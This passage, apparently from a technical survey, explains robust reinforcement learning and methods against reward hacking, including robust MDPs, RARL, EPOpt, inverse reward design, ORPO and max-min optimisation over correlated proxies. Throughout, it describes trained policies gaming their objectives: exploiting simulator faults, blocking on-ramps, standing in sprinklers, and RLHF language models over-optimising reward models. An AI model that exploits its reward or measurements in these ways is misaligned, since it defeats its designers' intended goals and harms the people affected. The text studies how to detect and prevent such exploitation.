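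The overestimate is larger still when most candidates are harmful. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studies language-model systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change makes a system worse by e, and the test's error has a standard deviation of e. About 16% of such changes look like improvements. For those, the test overstates the effect by 1.53e on average, so a real loss of e looks like a gain of 0.53e. An engineer who keeps every change that raises a policy's simulated score runs the same risk.

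### Errors that more simulation can't remove

Some errors come from simulating too few scenarios. Fresh scenarios expose these, which is why Lefringhausen and colleagues test a finished plan on scenarios the planner has never used. Other errors are in the simulator itself, so fresh scenarios from it contain them too, and a policy that benefits from them passes the test.

Researchers often overlook this. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* over a decade. All but two estimated a model from data and then used a model to calculate how much their chosen policy would help. Bastani and colleagues show that this method can produce large, spurious benefits even when all its usual justifications hold.

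In 1998, Robert Feldt reported a case of controllers exploiting a simulator. He used evolutionary search to write programs that would stop a landing aircraft with a braking cable, and scored them on how little force they put on the aircraft and pilot. Some programs earned perfect scores by applying a force that could have killed a real pilot, because the number was so large that it overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

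A simulator can be accurate on average and still be easy to exploit. Suppose it predicts 99% of state transitions correctly, and each visit to the other 1% earns an undeserved reward of 1. Over 100 steps, a policy that moves at random gains about 1 from the fault, while one that learns to stay there gains up to 100. Developers who checked the simulator only against the random policy's data would think its error was negligible.

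### Robust Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. It consists of states, actions, a cost for each step and a probability for each possible next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published methods for the case where these probabilities are uncertain. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single probability distribution P with a set U(s, a) for each state and action:

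V(s) = min over a of max over P in U(s, a) of { c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

Here V(s) is the worst-case future cost from state s, c is the cost of the present step, s′ is the next state drawn from P, and γ is a discount factor below 1. An algorithm can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge.

Policy A has a cost of 1 in ordinary scenarios and 20 in a bad one, while policy B always has a cost of 4. If the bad scenario has a probability of 10%, A has a mean cost of 2.9 and looks better. If the probability could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, A's worst mean cost is 4.8, so the robust choice is B.

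The recursion is exact only if the adversary can choose a different distribution for every state and action. This assumption, called rectangularity, often makes the adversary too powerful. A building loses heat at about the same rate all day, but a rectangular adversary can choose one rate at 20 degrees and another at 21. Linking the choices would be more realistic, but Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that this can make the problem computationally intractable.

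### Two early training methods

Large neural-network policies need a method that works with sampled runs. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, trains two networks in alternation:

1. The policy trains for a while against a fixed adversary, which pushes on the robot with limited force.
2. The adversary trains against the fixed policy, and its reward is the negative of the policy's reward.

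For a simulated one-legged hopping robot, for example, the adversary pushes on the foot. Pinto and colleagues then removed the adversary and tested the policies on several simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, the best RARL policy had an average reward of 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best policy from ordinary training. On the hopping robot, RARL was slightly behind, at 3,590 against 3,614. RARL's advantage was clearer when they changed the robots' weight or the friction of the ground, because its performance fell more slowly than that of ordinary training.

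EPOpt, which Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses many simulators instead of an adversary. Each update draws a batch of models with different physical parameters, runs the policy in each, and learns only from the worst 10% of runs. This is the CVaR policy gradient from the section on tail risk, with the models as scenarios. It also ignores successes outside the worst runs, so Rajeswaran and colleagues used all the runs early in training and only later restricted updates to the worst ones.

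In the main EPOpt test, the hopping robot's torso had a mass between 3 and 9, usually near 6. Policies trained at a single mass did well near that mass and badly elsewhere, while the EPOpt policy did well across the range. A policy can't rely on a simulator quirk that is present at a mass of 6 but absent at 4 if it is also trained at 4.

Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later work has kept their basic ideas of training against an adversary and training on a range of models.

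### How much caution should remain as data accumulate?

The designer must choose the adversary's strength in RARL and how widely the models vary in EPOpt. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, use data to make this kind of choice. Their method assigns a probability to each possible model, updates it as data arrive, and at each step averages the policy's value over the least favourable models.

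They prove that the resulting estimate is on average lower than the true value, and that the difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded transitions, so four times as much data halves it. For a single step, averaging over the worst 10% of models lowers the estimate by about 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 0.8 for the worst half.

The method applies its pessimism at every step, so it builds up. With a discount factor of 0.9 and equal uncertainty in every state, 1.75 standard deviations per step add up to nearly 16. This more than offsets the winner's advantage of 3.2 standard deviations in the thousand-policy example, so the method may also reject good policies that rely on less familiar states.

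This design suits errors caused by a shortage of data, because those errors shrink with more data at the same rate as the method's caution. The method assumes that one of the candidate models is correct. If they all share a fault, more data still reduce its caution and make it confident in a wrong model. The proof also treats the reward as deterministic and covers only uncertainty about the transitions.

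### Repairing the simulator where policies would exploit it

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, reverse the usual approach. Instead of training a policy to withstand bad simulators, they train a simulator to withstand exploitative policies. They seek the simulator M̂ that solves

min over M̂ of max over π of | V_π(M) − V_π(M̂) |

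where V_π(M) is the value of policy π in the real system M, and V_π(M̂) is its value in the simulator. In words, the best simulator is the one whose most misjudged policy is misjudged least. Ordinary training instead minimises the average prediction error on whatever data are available.

Comparing every policy would take too long, so they train one policy to look for errors. Each round goes like this:

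1. A second network, the critic, learns to detect differences between real transitions and the simulator's predictions.
2. The simulator trains to reduce those differences.
3. A data-collecting policy trains with the size of the prediction error as its reward. It then gathers new data in the real system, mostly where the simulator is worst.

Dann and colleagues prove that a policy's real and simulated values differ by at most a constant times the total prediction error the policy encounters. If a policy that seeks errors finds very few, no other policy can gain much from them.

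They illustrate this with an agent that must cross a room through a narrow gap in a wall while a strong wind pushes it downwards. Data from random movement contained too few visits to the gap, so the first simulator modelled the wind incorrectly. The critic detected the error, the next rounds collected data there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

On five simulated robots and pendulums, the method reduced errors in the most sensitive regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. On the pendulum, the error in these regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 because the simulator became less accurate elsewhere. The baseline trained only on the initial data, which under-represented the sensitive regions, so some of the improvement may come from collecting better data.

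A second experiment is more convincing because both methods had a million steps in the target environment. The baseline collected its data with a policy that maximised the task reward. Dann and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside each learned simulator. The policies from their simulator came close to the best possible performance on all four tasks, while those from the baseline failed on three. However, the target environment in these tests was itself a standard physics simulator, MuJoCo, rather than the real world.

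The third step could be expensive outside a simulation, since it sends a robot to places where nobody can predict what it will do. The search also works by comparing predictions with real observations, so it can find errors in predicted rewards, as well as in predicted motion, only if someone can observe the true reward. For policy C, the recorded cost leaves out the same term as the simulated cost, so the two agree and the critic detects no error.

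### Errors outside the set

Robust training offers no guarantee against an error that lies outside its uncertainty set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, Zanon and Gros (2019) let reinforcement learning adjust a robust controller's uncertainty set. The learning algorithm may shrink the set to make the controller less cautious, as long as the set still contains every recorded transition. As the section on robust MPC explained, recorded data can't guarantee that the set will also contain future transitions. Zanon and Gros add that, without further assumptions, only a set containing every possible state could give that guarantee. A set that large would be useless, because the controller would have to assume that any plan could lead to any state.

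Optimisation adds to this problem because a new policy may visit states and actions that the old one rarely visited. A policy's occupancy measure is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair. Dann and colleagues multiply the simulator's average error by a coverage constant κ, the largest ratio of any policy's occupancy of a pair to that pair's frequency in the data. If some policy visits a pair 50 times as often as it appears in the data, κ is at least 50. If a policy visits a pair that never appears in the data, no finite κ exists and the guarantee no longer holds.

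Training against an adversary has a similar weakness, because the policy learns to resist only the attacks it encounters. In 2020, Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues found that policies trained against a single adversary were often easy for a newly trained adversary to defeat, and were not reliably robust to changes in the robot's physics. Training against a randomly chosen member of a group of adversaries worked better. The cart-and-pole experiments of Yuan and colleagues, described in the previous section, are consistent with these findings.

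### Why a constant error survives every robust score

An exploit can also survive when the uncertainty set contains every future that could occur. Suppose that the measured cost of policy π in scenario i is

M_i(π) = T_i(π) − g(π)

where T_i is the true cost and g is the amount that the measurement leaves out. The error g may differ between policies but is the same in every scenario.

The mean of M is the mean of T minus g, because subtracting g from every number subtracts g from their average. The worst case is max_i (T_i − g) = (max_i T_i) − g. For CVaR, the adversary chooses weights q_i that add up to 1, so the weighted cost is

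q₁(T₁ − g) + … + q_N(T_N − g) = (q₁T₁ + … + q_N T_N) − g

The same g comes off for every choice of weights, so it also comes off the highest weighted cost. For all three scores,

ρ(M) = ρ(T) − g

Mathematicians call this property translation invariance. Adding scenarios, making α smaller or giving the adversary a larger budget can change ρ(T), but none of them reduces g.

Policy C has a true cost of 12 and a measured cost of 0.5 in every scenario, so g is 11.5. The measurements for A and B are correct, so g is zero for both. C therefore beats another policy on a measured score whenever C's true score is less than 11.5 above that policy's. The table shows how large g has to be for C to win.

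| Score | g needed to beat A | g needed to beat B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | more than 9.1 | more than 8 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | more than 1.5 | more than 8 |
| Worst case | any g, even zero | more than 8 |

A more cautious score makes it easier for C's exploit to beat A, but makes no difference against B. A's true cost is usually low but occasionally 20, while C's is always 12, so a cautious score favours C even without the advantage C gets from measurement error. In general, a score that penalises variation favours exploits that cause steady harm.

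Translation invariance is normally desirable, because adding a fixed fee to every plan should not change their ranking. Here, however, g varies between policies, and the measured costs don't show which policies it affects.

### Scenarios in which the exploit fails

The argument does not hold if g varies across scenarios. Suppose policy C's exploit fails in the tenth scenario, so its measured cost there equals its true cost of 12.

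| Score | A | B | C, exploit always works | C, exploit fails once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.9 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.65 |
| VaR, 20% level | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 10.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 6.25 |
| Worst case | 20 | 4 | 0.5 | 12 |

C still ranks first by mean and VaR, but B now ranks first by CVaR and worst case. At the 20% level, CVaR ranks B first if the exploit fails in more than about 6% of scenarios. At the 5% level, the threshold is about 1.5%.

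This explains why training on many models can stop some forms of simulator exploitation. If the models have different faults, a policy that exploits one model's faults does badly in the others and gets a poor tail score. But the exploit works in every model if they all share the same faulty code. Testing Feldt's programs on heavier or faster aircraft might not have exposed them, since every test would have used the same force calculation.

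### A mouse that learns to go to the corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied this exception mathematically and experimentally in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Goal misgeneralisation happens when a policy learns to pursue an unintended goal that matched the intended one during training. In their main example, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner whether or not the cheese is there.

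Their first theorem shows why ordinary training allows this. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and 2% of training mazes have the cheese somewhere other than the corner. A mouse that always goes to the corner earns, on average, at most 0.02 less than the best policy. Training that can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best can therefore stop at this one.

Their second theorem concerns minimax regret, where a policy's regret in a maze is the gap between its reward and the best possible reward there. The mouse can see the whole maze, so an ideal policy has zero regret everywhere. A policy whose highest regret is within 0.02 of the minimum therefore loses at most 0.02 in any maze, even if every maze it meets after training has the cheese away from the corner.

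Worst-case reward does not give the same protection. If one maze has no route to the cheese, every policy gets zero there, so all policies have the same worst-case reward, including the one that ignores the cheese. Regret avoids this tie because no policy could have done better in that maze, so every policy's regret there is zero. The study's appendix confirms that worst-case reward can allow a policy to pursue the wrong goal when some mazes offer only a low reward.

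The experiments compared ordinary training on randomly generated mazes with two methods that choose mazes where the policy's estimated regret is high. The simpler method, PLR, replays these mazes, and ACCEL also edits them to make new ones.

With ordinary training, the mouse reliably learned the right goal only when at least about 10% of the mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. In a second task, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and ordinary training needed the two to be apart in only about 1% of mazes. In a third, the mouse had to collect keys and open chests. Training mazes usually had few keys and many chests, so a policy could learn to value keys for their own sake. Ordinary training again needed about 10% of mazes to have many keys and few chests.

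The regret-based methods required the best possible reward for each maze. When the researchers calculated it exactly, ACCEL learned the intended goal in all three tasks, even when only one training maze in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. A more practical version estimated the best possible reward as the highest reward the mouse had achieved in that maze. In the task with keys and chests, the mouse seldom found a good solution to the rare mazes by chance, so this estimate was too low. This made large regrets look small, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

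The theorem and the experiments assume that the reward is correct in the mazes that separate the two goals. The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, wherever the cheese is. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded it for reaching the corner, a mouse that always went there would have no regret in any maze, and the adversary could not increase regret by moving the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge real reward functions may be wrong in such rare cases, and leave that problem to future work.

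## Does optimising against the worst plausible reward stop reward hacking?

As the first section noted, worst-case scoring can penalise policy C only if the uncertainty set includes other objectives. A planner can therefore keep a set of reward functions that the designers might have meant, score each policy by the function that gives it the worst result, and choose the policy with the best score. Researchers who use this method mostly maximise reward rather than minimise cost, so the worst case is the lowest reward.

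The set of plausible reward functions has to be wide enough to include one with the term missing from the proxy. But if it contains every possible reward function, the worst case is unboundedly bad for every policy, and the planner has no basis for choosing between them. The methods below use different kinds of evidence to find a useful set.

### Inverse reward design

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017, starting from the observation that designers write a reward function with particular environments in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. This proxy reward is therefore good evidence of what the designers want in those environments but poor evidence elsewhere.

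Their main example is a grid world called Lavaland. The designers have maps with grass, dirt paths and a target, and they write a reward that makes a robot follow the paths to the target. The robot's new map also contains lava, which the designers never considered. Inverse reward design handles this as follows:

1. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of grass, dirt and lava squares on the robot's route.
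2. For each candidate set of weights w, it calculates how well the robot's behaviour on the training maps would score if w were the true weights. It assumes that designers are more likely to write a proxy whose behaviour scores well.
3. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each w, given the proxy that the designers actually wrote.
4. The planner draws a sample of candidates and chooses the route whose lowest reward across the sample is highest.

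No training map contains lava, so every weight on lava fits the designers' choice of proxy reward equally well, and the planner stays as uncertain about that weight as it was at the start. Suppose the sampled weights on lava are −10, 0 and +10, and a shortcut across two lava squares saves 4 points over a detour. In the worst case, a weight of −10, the shortcut scores 16 points less than the detour, so the risk-averse planner takes the detour. In the Lavaland tests, a planner that treated the proxy as the true reward often crossed lava, while the risk-averse planner rarely did.

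Comparing scores across candidate reward functions requires a common zero point. Adding 100 to every route's reward under one candidate doesn't change which route scores highest under that candidate, but it can change which candidate gives the lowest score. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measured each candidate's reward relative to a baseline, such as the reward for the robot's behaviour in the training environment.

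### CVaR over reward functions

A single extreme candidate reward function can determine the worst case. Daniel Brown, Scott Niekum and Marek Petrik addressed this in 2020 with Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL). BROIL starts from a probability distribution over reward functions, usually inferred from demonstrations. It then maximises a mixture of the mean and CVaR, which is the mixed objective from the section on tail risk with reward functions in place of scenarios.

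Suppose crossing lava loses the robot 20 points under 10 of 100 equally likely reward functions and nothing under the rest, and the shortcut across it saves 4 points. Compared with the detour, the shortcut gains 2 points on average, but loses 6 on average under the worst 20 reward functions. If the weight on CVaR is ω, the shortcut's mixed score is 2 − 8ω, so the robot takes the shortcut when ω is below a quarter.

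Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a machine-replacement problem with uncertain costs and on a small grid world with an ambiguous demonstration. Changing the weight on CVaR produced policies ranging from those with the highest expected return to those with the best protection against unfavourable reward functions. BROIL can also score a policy by how much worse it performs than the demonstrator, which gives all the reward functions a common baseline.

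Both methods depend on the list of features. The Lavaland designers forgot to give lava a weight, but the robot's features still distinguished lava from dirt. If lava and dirt had shared the same feature values, no choice of weights could have penalised lava alone.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use the behaviour of a reference policy to define the set of plausible rewards, so nobody has to list the ways the proxy might be wrong. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it seems to correlate with the true objective under ordinary behaviour. On a motorway with human drivers, for example, higher average speeds usually mean shorter journeys.

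In one definition of reward hacking, a proxy is r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, weighted by that policy's occupancy measure. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

The correlation requirement excludes cases that nobody would call hacking, such as training a policy on the negative of the true reward. That would lower the true reward, but only because the training signal was never a reasonable proxy. The definition also allows the proxy and the true reward to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never visits. Earlier work on robust decision processes often assumed that the two differ by at most a fixed amount everywhere, which Laidlaw and colleagues found unrealistic.

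They tested the definition in five settings, each with a known flaw in its proxy:

- **Traffic.** This is the example from the first section, in which autonomous cars learn to block the on-ramps. The proxy is average speed, and the true reward is minus the total commuting time.
- **Pandemic.** A policy sets the level of lockdown in a simulated population with COVID-19, using test results. The proxy omits the political cost of its decisions.
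- **Glucose.** A policy gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures their health, while the proxy gives priority to saving money on insulin.
- **Tomatoes.** A robot in a grid world waters tomato plants. The proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, from which every plant appears to be watered.
- **Language model.** Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. A small reward model is the proxy, and a larger one plays the part of the true reward.

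In all five cases, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible reference policy. Optimising the proxy broke the correlation and reduced the true reward below the reference policy's.

### Staying close to the reference policy

Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so the proxy's correlation with the true reward is no evidence about what happens when cars do. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for visiting situations more often than the reference policy does. Their method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), maximises

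proxy reward − λ√χ²

χ² measures how much the two policies' occupancy measures differ. If L is the new policy's frequency for a state-action pair divided by the reference's, χ² is the average of (L − 1)² over the reference's visits. The theory sets λ to σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference policy, so the penalty is zero for a perfect proxy (r = 1) and grows as the proxy gets weaker.

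RLHF commonly uses a different penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action. In the glucose simulator, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step and incur only a small KL penalty, but the differences accumulate and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. A penalty on occupancy detects this because it compares the states the policies reach as well as their actions.

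The χ² penalty is also much larger than the KL penalty when the new policy visits situations that are rare under the reference policy. If the new policy visits a state-action pair 1,000 times as often as the reference does, each visit adds about 1,000 to χ² but only about 7 to the KL average, because KL uses the logarithm of the ratio.

The table shows each method's median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty strength for that method. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

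| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | ORPO | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

ORPO did better than the reference policy in all four settings. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward, but in the pandemic setting it achieved only 11%. Staying close to the reference prevented the worst outcomes there, but the proxy contained no information about political cost, so the policy could not learn to reduce it.

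The reference language model had a true score of 16.37. Training with no penalty gave 9.16, compared with 16.81 for the usual KL penalty and 16.94 for the χ² penalty. The model gives a single response to each prompt, so comparing actions is equivalent to comparing occupancy.

These results also depend on choosing the penalty strength that gives the highest true reward, which the designers of a real system can't observe.

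### Training against every correlated reward

ORPO still optimises one fixed proxy. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published in April 2026, Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng instead train a policy against an adversary that may choose any reward function with correlation r to the proxy:

max over π of min over R of E_π[R]

Here E_π[R] is policy π's average reward, with each state-action pair weighted by its occupancy. Liu and colleagues find the adversary's best choice with Lagrange multipliers, but a geometric argument gives the same answer more directly:

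1. **Put every reward on the same scale.** Subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, both taken over the reference policy's visits. The reference then scores 0 on every reward, so a policy's score is its gain over the reference in standard deviations. Let P be the normalised proxy and m the new policy's average of P.
2. **Separate the part that the proxy explains.** Every allowed reward has the form R = rP + √(1 − r²)·Q. Over the reference's visits, Q has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with P. The adversary can choose any such Q.
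3. **Average over the new policy's visits.** Its score is rm + √(1 − r²)·E_π[Q].
4. **Express this through the reference's visits.** The new policy's average of Q equals the reference's average of L·Q, where L is the ratio of visiting frequencies.
5. **Remove what the adversary can't use.** Since Q has no mean and no correlation with P, only L − 1 − mP affects the average. The mean square of this remainder is χ² − m².
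6. **Find the lowest possible average.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of L·Q can't be lower than −√(χ² − m²). The adversary reaches this limit by making Q low wherever the new policy goes more often than its pursuit of the proxy would explain.

The guaranteed gain over the reference policy is therefore

r·m − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − m²)

For example, suppose a policy's average proxy reward is 2 standard deviations above the reference's (m = 2) and χ² is 9. At r = 0.5, the formula gives 1 − 0.866 × 2.236, or about −0.94, so the policy might be worse than the reference. At r = 0.9, it gives 1.8 − 0.436 × 2.236, or about +0.83, so the policy must be better. The break-even point is r ≈ 0.75.

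### A disaster that nobody listed

The correlated set can include disasters the designers never thought of. Suppose the true reward equals the proxy except in one dangerous situation, where it is 50 proxy standard deviations lower. The reference policy is in this situation once in 10,000 steps. The proxy reward there is 4 standard deviations above average, so optimising the proxy favours policies that enter the situation more often.

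The correlation between the proxy and the true reward is still about 0.89, because the reference policy so rarely encounters the danger. If a new policy spends half its time in that danger and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, its proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations of the proxy reward, and its true reward falls by about 21 standard deviations of the true reward.

For this policy, χ² is about 2,499, and the max-min formula also gives a worst case of about −21. The adversary can't find a worse reward function because the disaster already occurs exactly where the two policies differ. The method didn't require anyone to specify the disaster, but it did require an accurate estimate of how rarely the reference policy encountered it.

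Worst-case scoring over rewards can therefore reject policy C, which scoring over ordinary scenarios could not. If C achieves its low measured cost through behaviour that is rare under an acceptable reference policy, χ² is large and C's score falls. But χ² can be small if the reference policy routinely uses the same exploit, and a policy that copies the reference gets no penalty.

### How much stronger is the guarantee?

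Liu and colleagues argue that ORPO gives only a weak guarantee against an adversarially chosen reward. ORPO's guaranteed gain, in the same units, is (m − √(1 − r²)·√χ²)/r. The table compares the two guarantees for the policy with m = 2 and χ² = 9.

| r | ORPO's guaranteed gain | Max-min guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.94 |
| 0.7 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

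The max-min guarantee can't be lower than ORPO's, because it is the exact minimum over the set. But for any policy that raises the proxy reward, both guarantees are positive exactly when m² is greater than (1 − r²)·χ², so they become positive at the same value of r. The max-min guarantee gives a better estimate of the size of the gain, but it doesn't certify any policy that ORPO's guarantee doesn't.

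The two methods can still train different policies. With a normalised proxy, ORPO multiplies its penalty by √(1 − r²), while the max-min method multiplies its own by √(1 − r²)/r. At r = 0.3, these factors are 0.95 and 3.18, so the max-min method usually penalises unfamiliar behaviour more heavily when the proxy is weak.

The condition for a guaranteed gain can be very hard to meet. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, m is at most √χ² for any policy. To guarantee a gain, m must reach at least 44% of that limit at r = 0.9, and at least 95% at r = 0.3. At 95%, the policy must make situations more or less common almost in proportion to their proxy reward. The system's dynamics may allow no such policy, in which case the exact solution to the max-min problem is to copy the reference policy, which has a guaranteed gain of zero.

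### Adding structure to the reward

An adversary that can choose any correlated reward may pick one that makes no practical sense. The linear variant of the max-min method therefore restricts the adversary to weighted sums of known features, as inverse reward design does. In the traffic simulator, the features include speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. The adversary's weights also show the designers which features leave a policy most vulnerable.

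To simplify the calculation, Liu and colleagues combine the features into new ones that are uncorrelated and on the same scale. Their derivation requires the adversary's weights on these combinations to be zero or positive. This isn't equivalent to requiring positive weights on the original features, although the derivation treats it that way. For example, if two features have a correlation of −0.5, a reward that depends only on the first has a negative weight on one of the combinations, so the adversary can't use it.

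The linear method needs a reference policy whose behaviour varies enough to separate the effects of the features. It also needs the features that matter to the true reward. The pandemic proxy in these experiments gave infections a weight of 10, lockdown severity 0.1 and smooth policy changes 0.01. The true reward added political cost, also with a weight of 10. An adversary limited to the proxy's three features can't choose a reward that directly includes political cost.

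### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues trained their policies in the same five settings, with five random seeds each. They report that the max-min policy had the best worst-case return over all correlated rewards, followed by the linear version. When the adversary could choose only linear rewards, the two swapped places. Each method came first on the score it had optimised, which confirms that the training worked but isn't independent evidence that it stops hacking. On the true reward, they claim only that their policies were competitive with the baselines.

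One of their tests shows a slightly clearer difference between the methods. They gave the adversary the features of the true reward, some of which were missing during training. The max-min policy's score hardly changed, while the linear policy's score fell. This suggests the extra structure is useful only if the designers choose suitable features.

Another test averaged each policy's return over 1,000 sets of reward weights drawn at each of several correlation levels. In the traffic and pandemic simulators, the max-min policy had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. At low correlations, the average returns became similar and the variance grew. This is closer to a test on unfamiliar rewards, although every sampled reward still satisfied the assumed correlation and used the true reward's features.

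The RLHF experiment included a baseline that combines several reward models. Its true return was only slightly higher than the reference policy's, and its worst-case return was lower than the max-min policy's.

### Estimating how unusual a policy is

Both ORPO and the max-min method need the ratio L, which nobody can calculate exactly in a large system. They estimate it with a discriminator, a neural network trained to distinguish the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. If the discriminator classifies a pair as the new policy's with high confidence, it gives the pair a high ratio. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy.

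Liu and colleagues found that the original ORPO program barely trained this network. In traffic, its loss stayed near 1.4, and a network that can't distinguish the policies at all has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Such a network estimates a ratio of 1 everywhere, which implies a χ² of zero. ORPO's policy was visiting situations that the reference rarely or never visited, so similarity between the policies doesn't explain the loss.

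They therefore reran ORPO with as much discriminator training as their own method received. This raised its worst-case returns and greatly reduced the time it spent in situations the reference policy never visited. Some of the difference between max-min and the original ORPO therefore comes from training the discriminator properly, so the retrained version is the fairer baseline for judging the new objective.

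With more training, the discriminator's loss in traffic fell to about 0.2. A discriminator with that loss can usually tell the two policies apart, so either the new policy had moved far from the reference or the discriminator had memorised its batch of data. The traffic policy also trained at r = 0.3, where a guaranteed gain requires 95% of the largest possible m. Any improvement in its true reward is therefore more likely to be an experimental result than a guaranteed one.

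### Situations the reference policy never visits

If the reference policy never visits a state-action pair, the correlation places no limit on the reward there. The adversary can make that reward arbitrarily low, so any policy that visits the pair has an unbounded worst case. The guaranteed-gain formula therefore applies only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits.

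Some of the trained policies left that range. Liu and colleagues excluded the affected runs from the worst-case returns. Including them would have left no finite number to compare, but the reported worst cases therefore omit the situations where the proxy is least reliable. The paper separately reports how much time each policy spent in unvisited situations, and readers need both figures to judge a policy.

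In the pandemic and glucose simulators, the discriminator found no unvisited situations. Liu and colleagues say this could be because it was not fully trained or couldn't detect rare events. They stopped training it early in both settings because longer training improved it very little.

Sample size also matters. The discriminator for the pandemic learned from batches of 3,860 steps. If the reference visits a situation once in 10,000 steps, and the steps are independent, a batch has a 68% chance of containing no example of it. From that batch alone, the network can't distinguish a rare situation from one the reference never visits. If the new policy's batch doesn't contain the situation either, the estimated χ² won't reflect any difference in how often the two policies visit it.

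### Guessing the correlation

Nobody can measure r without knowing the true reward, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. They trained policies at several values and chose the value whose policy had the best worst-case return. That value was 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for glucose, and 0.4 for both the tomatoes and RLHF.

This procedure avoids using the true reward, but it doesn't reveal the real correlation, r. The policy with m = 2 and χ² = 9 has a worst case of −0.94 if r = 0.5 and +0.83 if r = 0.9, and the policy's behaviour doesn't show which value of r is right.

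Underestimating the correlation r is safer than overestimating it. For any policy that raises the proxy reward, the guaranteed gain increases with r, so a guarantee calculated at 0.5 still holds if the real correlation is 0.9. Underestimating r reduces performance somewhat, because the policy stays closer to the reference than necessary. If the designers guess 0.9 and the real value is 0.5, a policy with a positive guarantee may be worse than the reference.

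A few human ratings of the reference policy's behaviour could give a rough estimate of the correlation. But a small sample will probably miss rare disasters, which also affect the correlation. In the example with the dangerous situation, a sample of 100 steps has only a 1% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the proxy and the true reward agree perfectly, so the estimated correlation is r = 1 and the penalty disappears.

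Robustness also can't make an uninformative proxy useful. Liu and colleagues point out that in glucose control, choosing a good combination of the many health measurements requires medical knowledge. If designers choose the combination arbitrarily, the proxy may have almost no correlation with patients' health. The max-min policy may still avoid some harm by staying near the reference, but Liu and colleagues expect it to perform poorly.

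### Discounting uncertain rewards

Disha Singha takes a different approach in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*. The policy reduces an action's estimated value wherever its own estimates or its human raters disagree. It needs no reference policy and no value for r. The score of an action is

estimated value / (1 + λ(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

where σ_m is the disagreement among several estimates of the action's value and σ_h is the disagreement among raters. The constants λ, α and β control the size of the discount.

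The main test was a grid world with a goal worth 10 points and a trap worth 4 points of proxy reward, which the agent could collect repeatedly. An ordinary learning algorithm visited the trap 16.2 times per episode. Discounting the value by the disagreement among estimates cut this to 4 visits, discounting by the disagreement among raters cut it to 9, and discounting by both cut it almost to zero. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting the value still left 13.5 visits, so most of the reduction came from the discounting.

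However, the raters were simulated, and the simulation made them disagree most at the traps. One rater's noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 everywhere else. The experiment shows that a policy can use disagreement as a warning of a flaw, but gives no evidence that real raters would provide that warning.

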